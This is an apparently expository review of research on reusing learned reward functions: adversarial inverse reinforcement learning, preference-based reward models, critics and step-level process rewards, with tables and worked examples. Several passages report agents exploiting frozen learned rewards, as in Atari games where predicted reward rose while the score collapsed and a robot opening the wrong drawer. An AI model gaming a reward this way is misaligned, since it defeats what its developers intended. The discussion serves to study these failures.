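The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and a new policy trained on it was optimal after the researchers replaced all the transition probabilities. The state-action version recovered a shaped advantage, and a new policy trained on that was only slightly better than acting at random.

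The second test was a maze with a wall that the learner had to pass on the left during training and on the right during testing. The third used a four-legged robot called the ant, which learned to run with all its legs and then had to move forward with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Numbers in the table are average returns over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier design that applies the same form of discriminator to whole trajectories instead of single steps.

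| What the researchers reused | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL reward on state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL reward on state and action | Favoured the old path, now blocked | Did not move forward |
| AIRL reward on state only | Reached the goal consistently | 130.3 |

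With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. This is good evidence that the reward captured the task and not just the expert's movements. However, a policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and the policy trained on the learned reward reached only about 41% of that.

The other rows are weaker evidence about learned rewards than they seem. GAN-GCL did badly even in the original tasks, so there was no working reward to transfer. The GAIL row tests an old policy in a new environment, and GAIL's discriminator was never used as a reward to train a new learner.

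The state-only restriction also lowered the first learner's return. On an unchanged HalfCheetah, AIRL's return was 1,839.8 with state and action but 891.9 with state only. The expert's was 1,811.2.

### A new learner without a new environment

In the AIRL rows, a new policy trains on the old reward in a new environment, so a failure could come from either the new policy or the new environment. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of changing only the policy.

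Their method also trains a discriminator between the expert's states and the learner's, but only to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner does. The method uses these ratios to update a separate reward network, raising the reward of trajectories through states that the learner visits too rarely. When the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, every ratio is 1 and the updates stop. The reward network keeps what it has learned, whereas a GAIL reward becomes the same everywhere.

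Ni and colleagues learned rewards from a single expert trajectory, froze them, and trained new policies from scratch in the same environment. They compared f-IRL with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), an older method that looks for a reward that makes the expert's trajectories likely. The scores below are fractions of the expert's return, and the f-IRL figures average three versions of the method.

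| Robot | MaxEnt IRL, first learner | MaxEnt IRL, new learner | f-IRL, first learner | f-IRL, new learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The new learners did about as well as the first ones, and better on the ant task. This may be because the first learner spent much of its training on unfinished versions of the reward, while the new learner had the finished one throughout. Both methods clearly pass this form of the retraining test, though it is a mild one because the new learners used the same algorithm as the first.

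AIRL's reward scored −0.03 on HalfCheetah in the same test, but the first learner had reached only 0.19, so this result doesn't show that AIRL rewards fail on reuse. Ni and colleagues had replaced AIRL's original policy-training algorithm, TRPO, with SAC, and their version imitated poorly on every robot.

They also repeated the disabled-ant test. The f-IRL reward gave a return of 141.1 and MaxEnt IRL 145.5, slightly above AIRL's 130.3 and still less than half of what the true reward gives. (Their figure for GAIL, −29.9, is the maze score from the AIRL paper and not the ant score, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

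### Averaging old discriminators

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, keeps GAIL's discriminator as the reward but repairs it in two ways. First, it averages the rewards from copies of the discriminator saved every five iterations over a run of 500, because early copies can correct a beginner's mistakes and late copies can refine good behaviour. Second, to make the reward depend less on the environment's dynamics, it uses two encoders to compress the state and the action before they reach the discriminator, and penalises the encoders for keeping information that predicts the next state. Unlike AIRL, DARL allows rewards that depend on actions.

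In an experiment on HalfCheetah with averaging but no penalty, the frozen reward could train a new policy in the original environment, but the policy learned nothing useful when gravity varied. With the penalty added, the reward worked in both cases. Averaging therefore seems to let the reward train a new learner, and adding the penalty seems to let it do so in a new environment too.

In the original environments, DARL's reward trained new policies to expert level on three of the four robots. On the fourth, Hopper, it worked better without the penalty. In environments with varying gravity, Luo and colleagues measured how often the learned reward matched the true reward on whether a policy update was an improvement. DARL's rewards matched at least 91% of the time on every robot, compared with 26% to 70% for GAIL's and 29% to 61% for state-only AIRL's. Training GAIL's single discriminator on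 a store of all past behaviour helped less reliably than using many saved copies. It raised the match rate on three robots but lowered it from 63% to 33% on HalfCheetah.

The penalty's weight needs careful tuning because performance was sensitive to it, and the values used ranged from 0.0003 to 1 across the four robots. Someone without access to the true reward would have no obvious way to choose the right value. When the researchers changed joint damping as well as gravity, DARL's reward did much worse on the ant than reusing the old policy.

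### When is an AIRL reward recoverable?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AIRL's poor results in later papers come partly from the algorithm that trains the policy. PPO learns only from the current policy's behaviour and, in its basic form, maximises reward alone. SAC reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that if the expert simply maximises reward while the learner uses SAC, the recovered reward contains an extra term. This term depends on how random the policy is in the next states, and therefore on the original environment.

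One proposal is to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy on it with SAC. In tests on five pairs of environments, including harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long, the new policy did nearly as well in every pair as SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC did badly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards saved at several random points late in training also worked, so success did not depend on choosing a lucky version.

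The problem is more likely to be the combination of SAC with AIRL than SAC itself. Ni and colleagues used SAC throughout, and their rewards still trained new policies. AIRL's reward already includes an entropy bonus, the −log π term, so SAC adds a second. The proof does not show that entropy bonuses are harmful in themselves. The original AIRL theory assumes that the expert and the learner both have one, and under that assumption no extra term appears.

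In the later *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), two of whom worked on the earlier paper, instead blame the unstable updates that come from reusing old experience. Testing an algorithm that reuses experience but has no entropy bonus could help decide between the two explanations. The earlier experiments included one, TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation, so the results don't favor either explanation.

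Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Luo and colleagues trained both AIRL and the new policies with PPO, and the state-only AIRL rewards still failed when gravity varied. In the same setting, PPO learned well from the true reward and from DARL's reward, so using PPO for the new policy cannot fully explain the failure. The true reward may have depended on actions, which would violate AIRL's main assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

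Both 2024 papers also replace the decomposability assumption with the condition that P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P contains the optimal policy's probabilities of moving between states and I is the identity matrix. This means there cannot be two or more separate groups of states that the policy never leaves once it enters. The earlier paper gives an example in which a middle state leads to either of two dead ends, and AIRL cannot recover the reward even though the environment is decomposable.

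The new condition is not sufficient, although Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call it necessary and sufficient. It holds in an environment with two rooms and a single action, which always moves the learner to the other room. But the expert there behaves identically whatever the reward is, so no method could recover the reward from demonstrations. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also prove that the condition almost always holds in large environments with random transition probabilities. But in these environments nearly every state can lead to nearly every other in one step, which is very unlike a maze or a walking robot.

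### How much of the dependence remains

It seems that most of the dependence on the first learner can be removed. The successful methods don't rely on the last discriminator alone: f-IRL accumulates a separate reward, DARL averages many discriminators, and AIRL divides out the policy. Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated robots and mazes, and the largest change of learner tested is a switch from PPO to SAC.

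The dependence on the environment is harder to remove, because demonstrations from one environment fit many rewards that conflict in other environments. AIRL selects among them by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, and DARL uses a penalty that needs tuning for each robot. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) still lists this ambiguity among the basic challenges for inverse reinforcement learning and for the related methods that economists use to infer preferences from choices.

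## Rewards learned from preferences in simulated control and Atari games

Rewards learned from human comparisons often fail with a new learner, because the first learner's behaviour determines which clips people get to compare. They should still be easier to reuse than GAN discriminators, because the correct reward, unlike the correct discriminator, doesn't depend on the learner. If people prefer a clip of a robot running to a clip of it falling over, they do so whichever policy produced the clips.

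### How the training loop works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out the standard method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward network's scores.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
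3. The reward network trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The network scores single steps but people compare whole clips, so the method adds up the scores in each clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. If the totals are 3 and 2, the formula gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is then 0.31 if the person picked clip 1 and 1.31 if they picked clip 2. People sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%.

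The method in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" averages three reward networks, each trained on a different random resample of the human comparisons, and selects the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most for people to compare. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. All of these results are for the learner that was trained alongside the reward networks.

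### Collecting every comparison at the start

In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the results were poor. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips didn't include, and the reward network had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies. Early in training, a Pong policy misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early comparisons probably contained much more information about missing than about scoring.

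Here a reward fitted to the behaviour of a policy early in training had to guide a more capable one. The retraining test usually does the reverse, giving an untrained policy a reward from the end of another policy's training.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations to the loop and used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, which they mostly simulated from the game's score. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

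The new agents did not do significantly better than the first learners in any game, although having a finished reward model from the beginning should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found behaviour that kept raising the predicted reward but made the game score collapse. In joint training, an annotator can mark such behaviour as bad once it becomes common, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

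These three games were chosen because they are hard to explore. Agents trained on preferences without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The comparisons for these games may therefore have come mostly from situations close to the demonstrated route, leaving the reward model with little information about the rest of the game.

Checking the first learner's behaviour might not have revealed the problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model from the most successful run with simulated preferences agreed well with the true score when the policy trained with it played. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that sometimes produced poor policies even though they predicted over 99% of held-out comparisons correctly. The Atari experiment froze only one reward model per game, so it doesn't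 show how often such models fail.

### Better first learners, worse new learners

McKinney and colleagues tested one possible cause by changing how long the first learner trained between rounds of comparisons. Every run on HalfCheetah collected 2,000 simulated comparisons over 50 rounds, or 40 per round. The first learner trained for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, depending on the run, which meant 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds.

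More training improved the first learners but made the new learners worse. Someone who judged the rewards by the first learner's performance would have picked the 8-million-step setting, whose rewards were the least useful for training new learners.

The likely explanation is the mix of clips being compared. In an example run with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed high-reward running, because the learner had become competent early in the sequence of rounds. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, mediocre and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that when the reward network has few comparisons from the transition between bad and good running, it overfits to good running and then guides a randomly initialised policy poorly. This differs from the forgetting in GANs, because the network continues to train on its early comparisons, although later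 ones heavily outnumber them.

The hypothesis fits the results, but the experiment changed both the first learner's training and the mix of clips at once. A more direct test would be to add clips of bad running to the 8-million-step data and retrain.

### How an ensemble prevented the failures

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid where a wall with a narrow gap separates an "inside" half from an "outside" half. The true reward favours staying inside. The first learners usually stayed there, so few comparisons involved the outside.

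McKinney and colleagues calculated the new learner's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so a weak training signal could not have caused any failure. With a single reward network, some new learners did much better than their first learners, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was averaged over five networks, every new learner did at least as well as its first learner. Averaging made almost no difference to the first learners, so the usual evaluation would have missed its main benefit.

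The single networks failed because they wrongly gave some outside cells very high scores. One such cell ruins a policy if it scores higher than every inside cell, because the policy will go there and stay. Averaging helps because different networks tend to make different mistakes.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 200 outside cells have no data, a network's scores for them are random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best inside cell scores 2. With one network, the chance that at least one outside cell scores higher than 2 is about 99%. Averaging five independent networks lowers the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to below 0.1%. Real networks share some of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

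### Where more training did no harm

Training the first learner for longer did not significantly hurt new learners in a simpler 10-by-10 grid, where the learner starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching another. The new learners did slightly better than the first learners. The learned rewards did move further from the true reward by one standard distance measure, but this had no visible effect on the new policies. McKinney and colleagues suggest that such a small task leaves little room for partial failure, because the first learner either finds the best policy for the learned reward in each round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

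They also note that their tasks have simple true rewards, and that the Atari failures may have a different cause. Ensembles and shorter training may not help in larger tasks. The HalfCheetah runs used a single reward network, so it isn't even clear whether an ensemble would have helped there.

### Which behaviour people should compare

If poor coverage is the problem, the data should include plenty of bad behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used almost only bad behaviour in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They trained an agent on the true reward, recorded it at 100 points during training and ranked the recordings by quality. For HalfCheetah, they fitted rewards to only the worst 9, 12 or 24 recordings, then trained a new policy from scratch on the average of five reward networks. Across their robot and Atari tasks,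 the new policies often did more than twice as well as the best recording used to fit the reward.

This is encouraging because the agent in the recordings never trained on the learned reward, so the reward could not depend on having already corrected that agent's mistakes. It also shows that a reward fitted to early behaviour can sometimes guide a much better policy, unlike in Pong. The ranked recordings showed an agent gradually improving, which probably helped the networks recognise improvement. However, the robots also trained with a standard penalty for large joint forces, so the learned reward was not their only training signal.

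Another option is to ask people about behaviour that no learner has produced yet. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses a model of the environment to generate informative examples for people to evaluate. The resulting rewards transferred well to new environments in simulated tasks such as car racing. But the method needs a good environment model, which is difficult to learn in complex visual settings.

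In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) get more information from unlabelled behaviour by also training the reward network to predict what happens next, using every step the policy has taken. With 50 comparisons, their method matched existing methods that used 500 on three simulated movement tasks. But the policies trained alongside their rewards, so the results don't show whether the rewards would work for a new learner.

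When comparisons are scarce, covering a broad range of behaviour leaves fewer for what the current policy does. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that existing methods waste feedback on behaviour the current policy is unlikely to repeat, and recommends concentrating on what it does now. This is sensible if only the first learner matters, but someone who wants to reuse the reward with another learner has reason to collect some comparisons of behaviour the current policy no longer shows.

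### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a flawed hand-written reward and learn only a correction g:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. It then refits the correction g to all the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss and two penalties. One penalty keeps g close to zero for pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks incorrectly, the other penalty keeps g close to zero for the better behaviour, so that g mostly lowers the score of the worse one. In the traffic example, this means penalising cars that block the on-ramp.

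This design should help with coverage in two ways. The hand-written reward still gives some guidance in situations that the comparisons don't cover. Each comparison also includes behaviour from the reference policy, so clips of the latest policy can't make up most of the data. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the range of situations the reference policy visits matters more than how well it performs.

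Policies retrained on the repaired rewards did well, except that the glucose policy got worse when trained for much longer than during the repair. The extra training may have led the policy into behaviour that no comparison had covered. Another possible explanation is that the glucose task's hand-written reward penalises good treatment for being expensive, whereas the method's penalties suit rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair, which is safe but prevents a new learner from benefiting from more training. They did not retrain policies on the rewards from competing methods, so it is unclear whether repaired rewards are more reusable than ordinary preference rewards.

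They also prove that, under strong assumptions such as error-free preferences, the repaired reward's best policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The proof relies on all of the best policy's possible behaviour having been compared with the reference policy's. So the guarantee doesn't cover a different policy found by a new learner, even if the repaired reward scores it equally highly.

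### Wrong rewards that still work

A reward can also have serious errors and still train a good policy. In CoinFlipGoal, the environment from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, the learner should get 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network instead learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. This works because the learner covers the goal when it reaches it. The researchers then added a second goal, which changed the network's scores:

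| Position of the learner | Goals visible | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, learner elsewhere | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| One goal, learner on it | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Two goals, learner elsewhere | 2 | 0 | slightly negative |
| Two goals, learner on one | 1 | 1 | about 0 |

With two goals, the network outputs about 0 for a success that should earn 1. But reaching a goal still scores higher than staying away, and new policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward.

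The results were messier in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. A policy trained on this noisy reward still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward without the display. With the display present, the figures were 712 and 1,746. The noisy reward was therefore far from perfect but still useful for training.

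A learned reward can therefore score some behaviour incorrectly and still work for a new learner. It fails only if its errors make some bad behaviour more rewarding than the good behaviour available to that learner.

### The same frozen reward with different starting policies

Developers now also fine-tune robots against general-purpose reward models that score camera images of a task. These models are frozen and were not trained alongside the robot's policy, but their effect can still depend on that policy. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, starting from two different policies, and measured changes in how often it succeeded and how often it opened the wrong drawer.

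| Starting policy | Reward | Success (points) | Wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Supervised | RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Supervised | True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Previously trained on learned rewards | Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Previously trained on learned rewards | True task progress | +13.3 | −1.6 |

Both learned rewards increased success, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen nothing wrong. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores far higher than the robot's more common failure of achieving very little. Training replaced these low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures.

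Luo, Xu and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises moving too far from the starting policy. In the ideal case, each outcome's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. An outcome becomes more common if it scores sufficiently well compared with what the policy already does. For example, suppose that success scores 0.6, the wrong drawer 0.5 and other failures 0.2, with β = 0.2:

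| Starting policy | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy, before training | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Weak policy, after training | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| Strong policy, before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Strong policy, after training | 75% | 23% | 2% |

The same reward makes wrong-drawer failures more common for the weak policy and less common for the strong one, even though it ranks success highest. The difference comes from limited training, since both policies would almost always succeed with a small enough β.

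The researchers also applied this rule to a second task, where the robot had to stack a particular cube. Before training, they predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. Wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. The prediction takes little work because it needs only the starting policy's behaviour and the reward model's scores for it, but a developer would have to repeat it for every new starting policy.

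## Critics, step-level rewards and log-probability rewards

The frozen drawer rewards affected two robots differently, but the same standard for a correctly opened drawer applied to both. A critic's correct scores, however, depend on the policy. So do many of the step-level rewards used to train language models to reason, because developers estimate them from one model's attempts to finish a solution.

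### Values and advantages

Let π be a policy, s a state and a an action. Three quantities describe how well π does:

V^π(s) = average total reward that π collects from s onwards

Q^π(s, a) = average total reward after taking a in s, if π makes every later choice

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The last one is the advantage, which also appears in the AIRL section. For a language model solving a maths problem, the state is the problem plus the solution so far, and the action is the next step. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, V and Q are both probabilities of success.

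Suppose a weak solver and a strong solver each currently pick step X and step Y equally often. Step X leads to a subproblem that the weak solver finishes 20% of the time and the strong one 90%. Step Y leads to one that both finish 50% of the time.

| | Weak solver | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Success after X | 20% | 90% |
| Success after Y | 50% | 50% |
| V before the choice | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Advantage of X | −0.15 | +0.20 |
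| Advantage of Y | +0.15 | −0.20 |

Now we distil a critic from the weak solver by training a network to reproduce that solver's values, and use it to choose steps for the strong solver. The critic scores Y higher, so the strong solver succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%. A critic's values are by definition relative to a solver. These values are correct for the weak solver, and more data from it would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

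The optimal value function V* depends only on the task, not the learner, because V*(s) is the most reward that any policy could collect from s. But it isn't necessarily useful to every learner. V* is at least 0.9 after X, because the strong solver achieves that. If V* is 0.6 after Y, a weak solver that follows it will choose X and succeed only 20% of the time. V* may also provide very little information about written solutions. A model can usually cross out a mistake and start again, so some continuation leads to the right answer from almost any point, and V* is close to 1 almost everywhere.

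### When the wrong critic does harm

The damage depends on how the learner uses the critic. PPO, the training algorithm used in the AIRL experiments, estimates advantages with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate for a step is the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's value over the step. The weak solver's critic then gives X an estimate of 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, which discourages the strong solver from taking X, its better step.

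At λ = 1, the estimate is the reward the learner went on to collect minus the critic's value before the step. The strong solver averages 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 for X and 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 for Y, so X correctly ranks above Y. The critic now serves only as a baseline. Shan, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that a baseline does not change the training objective on average, so an imperfect critic does limited harm there. It mainly makes the training signal noisier.

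Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a similar result for rewards. If a learner's reward at every step is the advantage A^μ of any policy μ, and it maximises the sum over the whole solution, its best policy is the same as under the original reward. With the weak solver as μ, the strong solver loses 0.15 for taking X but gains 0.8 if it then finishes the subproblem, because the weak solver's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 1. Averaged over successes and failures, the total is 0.55 for X and 0.15 for Y. This has the same effect as the reward shaping in the AIRL section, with V^μ as Φ.

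So the weak solver's advantages mislead a learner that judges each step separately, but not one that sums the advantages over the whole solution. Beam search, for example, keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions, so it could drop X before the strong solver can finish.

Using Q^μ as the reward for each step can produce a poor policy even when the learner maximises the sum over all steps. Jia and colleagues construct a task, with total rewards between 0 and 1, where the policy that maximises this sum scores at least 1/3 below the best policy. Q^μ is high for any step that leaves the learner in a good position, even if the step does not improve that position, which is what the advantage measures. For example, if μ succeeds 90% of the time from the current position, a step that merely restates the question can earn 0.9.

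Adding up advantages removes the dependence on μ in principle. In practice, a trained network only estimates A^μ, and the guarantee weakens if a learner often takes steps that are rare in the network's training data.

### Tandem learners and missing data

Poor data coverage can also make a learner fail when its training targets are exactly right. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. Each agent's network estimated Q for every action, and the agent usually played the action with the highest estimate. The active agent learned from its own play. The passive agent had the same architecture but different initial weights, and it trained on the same batches of that play in the same order. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for the active agent.

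These agents calculate their training targets partly from their own estimates, so the passive agent might have failed because its targets were worse. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by giving it the active agent's targets, so both networks received the same inputs and targets throughout. The passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong.

They attribute the failure mainly to gaps in the data, where the network's estimates are wrong. If the active agent overrates a bad action, it tries the action and corrects its estimate. The passive agent overrates different actions, which the active agent may rarely try. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

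In another version, the researchers copied a partly trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started with the same policy that generated its data, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the copy was trained only to predict the returns that the frozen policy received. Its predictions were accurate for the actions that policy usually took but poor for rare ones, so choosing the action with the highest predicted return led to bad play. A critic can therefore evaluate its own policy well and still be a poor basis for improving it.

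The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. Training the passive network to copy the active network's outputs, a form of critic distillation, also helped greatly and closed the gap in some games. It probably helped because the outputs include estimates for actions the active agent seldom took.

These experiments reuse data and targets rather than freezing an objective and applying it to new behaviour. They show that if a new learner fails after inheriting both an objective and a fixed dataset, the failure is weak evidence against the objective. The retraining test avoids this problem because the new learner produces its own data.

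### Step-level rewards from one model's completions

A step-level reward, also called a process reward, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Human labels for every step are expensive, so developers often generate them automatically. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual method, which Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM popularized. A language model, the completer, takes a partial solution and finishes it N times. If M of the completions reach the correct answer, the last step of the partial solution gets the label M/N, so 12 correct completions out of 16 give a label of 0.75. Developers then train a process reward model to predict these labels for new solutions.

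The label estimates Q^π, where π is the completer. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on such labels predicts the completer's chance of success, which can be very different from whether the step is correct. A good completer may recover from a wrong step, and a poor one may fail after a correct step.

Labels for correctness would not depend on any learner. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to such labels by keeping a solution only when the completions and a judge model agree on where its first error is. This filter kept about 40% of 860,000 examples. A reward model trained on these examples was significantly better at finding errors than one trained on the full set of completion labels, but the two models differed little in choosing the best of several complete solutions.

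### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step-level reward should measure progress instead of correctness, because a model may need trivial or even wrong steps to find an answer. They measure progress as the advantage of a separate policy μ, called the prover. A step's total score is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the learner and α sets the weight of the prover's advantage. During reinforcement learning, the Q^π part comes from the learner's own final answers.

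The prover should differ from the learner because ordinary reinforcement learning already uses the learner's own advantages, and adding them again provides nothing new. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds regardless of the step, so both have advantages near zero.

A convenient way to vary a prover's strength is to give a model K attempts and count a success if any attempt is correct. If the model succeeds with probability p on one attempt, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a good step raises p from 10% to 30%:

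| Prover | Success before the step | Success after | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 34% | 76% | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 97% | almost 100% | 0.03 |

The prover with four attempts gives the clearest signal for this learner. Four attempts would be too many for a learner that already succeeds 90% of the time, because the prover would succeed before and after almost every step.

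Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a helpful prover. Its advantages should vary across the steps the learner takes, which is closely related to reward variance, and they should not conflict too much with the learner's own advantages. The weak solver in the earlier example conflicts with the strong one on both steps, but the combined score can still rank the steps correctly. The score is 0.9 − 0.15α for X and 0.5 + 0.15α for Y, so X stays ahead while α is below about 1.3.

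The main experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on competition maths. The researchers trained networks to predict the prover's advantages and used them in beam search. Beam search with these networks was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and picking one with a reward model for final answers, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. With the 2B model as the learner, the best-of-4 prover beat the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 9B model was the best prover for the 27B model, better than the 27B model itself.

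In reinforcement learning, adding the step-level rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over final-answer rewards alone and needed five to six times fewer samples. The original 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and 9B learners. The learners overtook their provers within a few updates, but the frozen step-level rewards continued to help. This is good evidence that a reward based on a weaker model's abilities can train a stronger model. But the learners always also received the final-answer reward, so the experiments don't show what the frozen reward would do alone.

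Progress labels may also be better for finding errors. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), reward models trained on prover advantages averaged an F1 score of 36.6 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. Those trained on ordinary completion labels averaged 27.7.

### Step-level rewards on other models

Several recent papers test step-level reward models on language models that did not produce the reward models' training labels. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared the scores of existing reward models with how often various language models finished the solutions correctly. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems.

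Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split this kind of error into two parts. If π₁ produced the labels and π₂ is the model now in use, then

score − π₂'s success rate = (score − π₁'s success rate) + (π₁'s success rate − π₂'s success rate)

Better training and more data can shrink the first bracket, but the second remains even if the reward model is perfect. In the earlier example, a perfect reward model for the strong solver gives a reward that is 0.7 too high when the weak solver takes X.

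A reward model trained on problems with images was tested on a weaker model with 2 billion parameters, whose true success rate was estimated from 16 completions of each partial solution. The reward model's scores were too high on average, even for problems similar to its training data, and the error was larger on unfamiliar problems. A separate test on familiar problems, with no change of model, had found errors centred on zero. The change to a weaker model is therefore a likely cause of the bias, although the two tests used different problem sets.

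When developers use a reward model's scores to decide how many solutions to sample, scores that are too high can lead them to sample too few. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, a model that succeeds half the time needs 5 attempts, but one that succeeds 20% of the time needs 14. If the reward model estimates a 50% success rate when the true rate is 20%, sampling stops after 5 attempts, and the chance that at least one is correct is only 67%.

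Park and colleagues fix this by refitting the reward model's last layer to completions from the model in use, and they prefer a cautious low estimate to an average. Qiao and colleagues average several reward models, giving more weight to those with low scores. Favoring low scores makes sense when the solver is weaker than the one that produced the labels. But developers more often replace a model with a stronger one, which makes the old scores more likely to be too low, and lowering them further would increase the error. Other methods, such as PRIME, update the step-level rewards during training.

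Choosing between solutions only requires scores that rank them correctly, so scores that are all too high can still work. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports strong results when a 7B step-level reward model guided the search of a 72B model. It also reports that the best search method depends on both the solver and the reward model. Changing the solver can change the order of the correct scores as well as their level, as X and Y show, and no uniform rescaling can fix the order.

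### Giving the critic information about the learner

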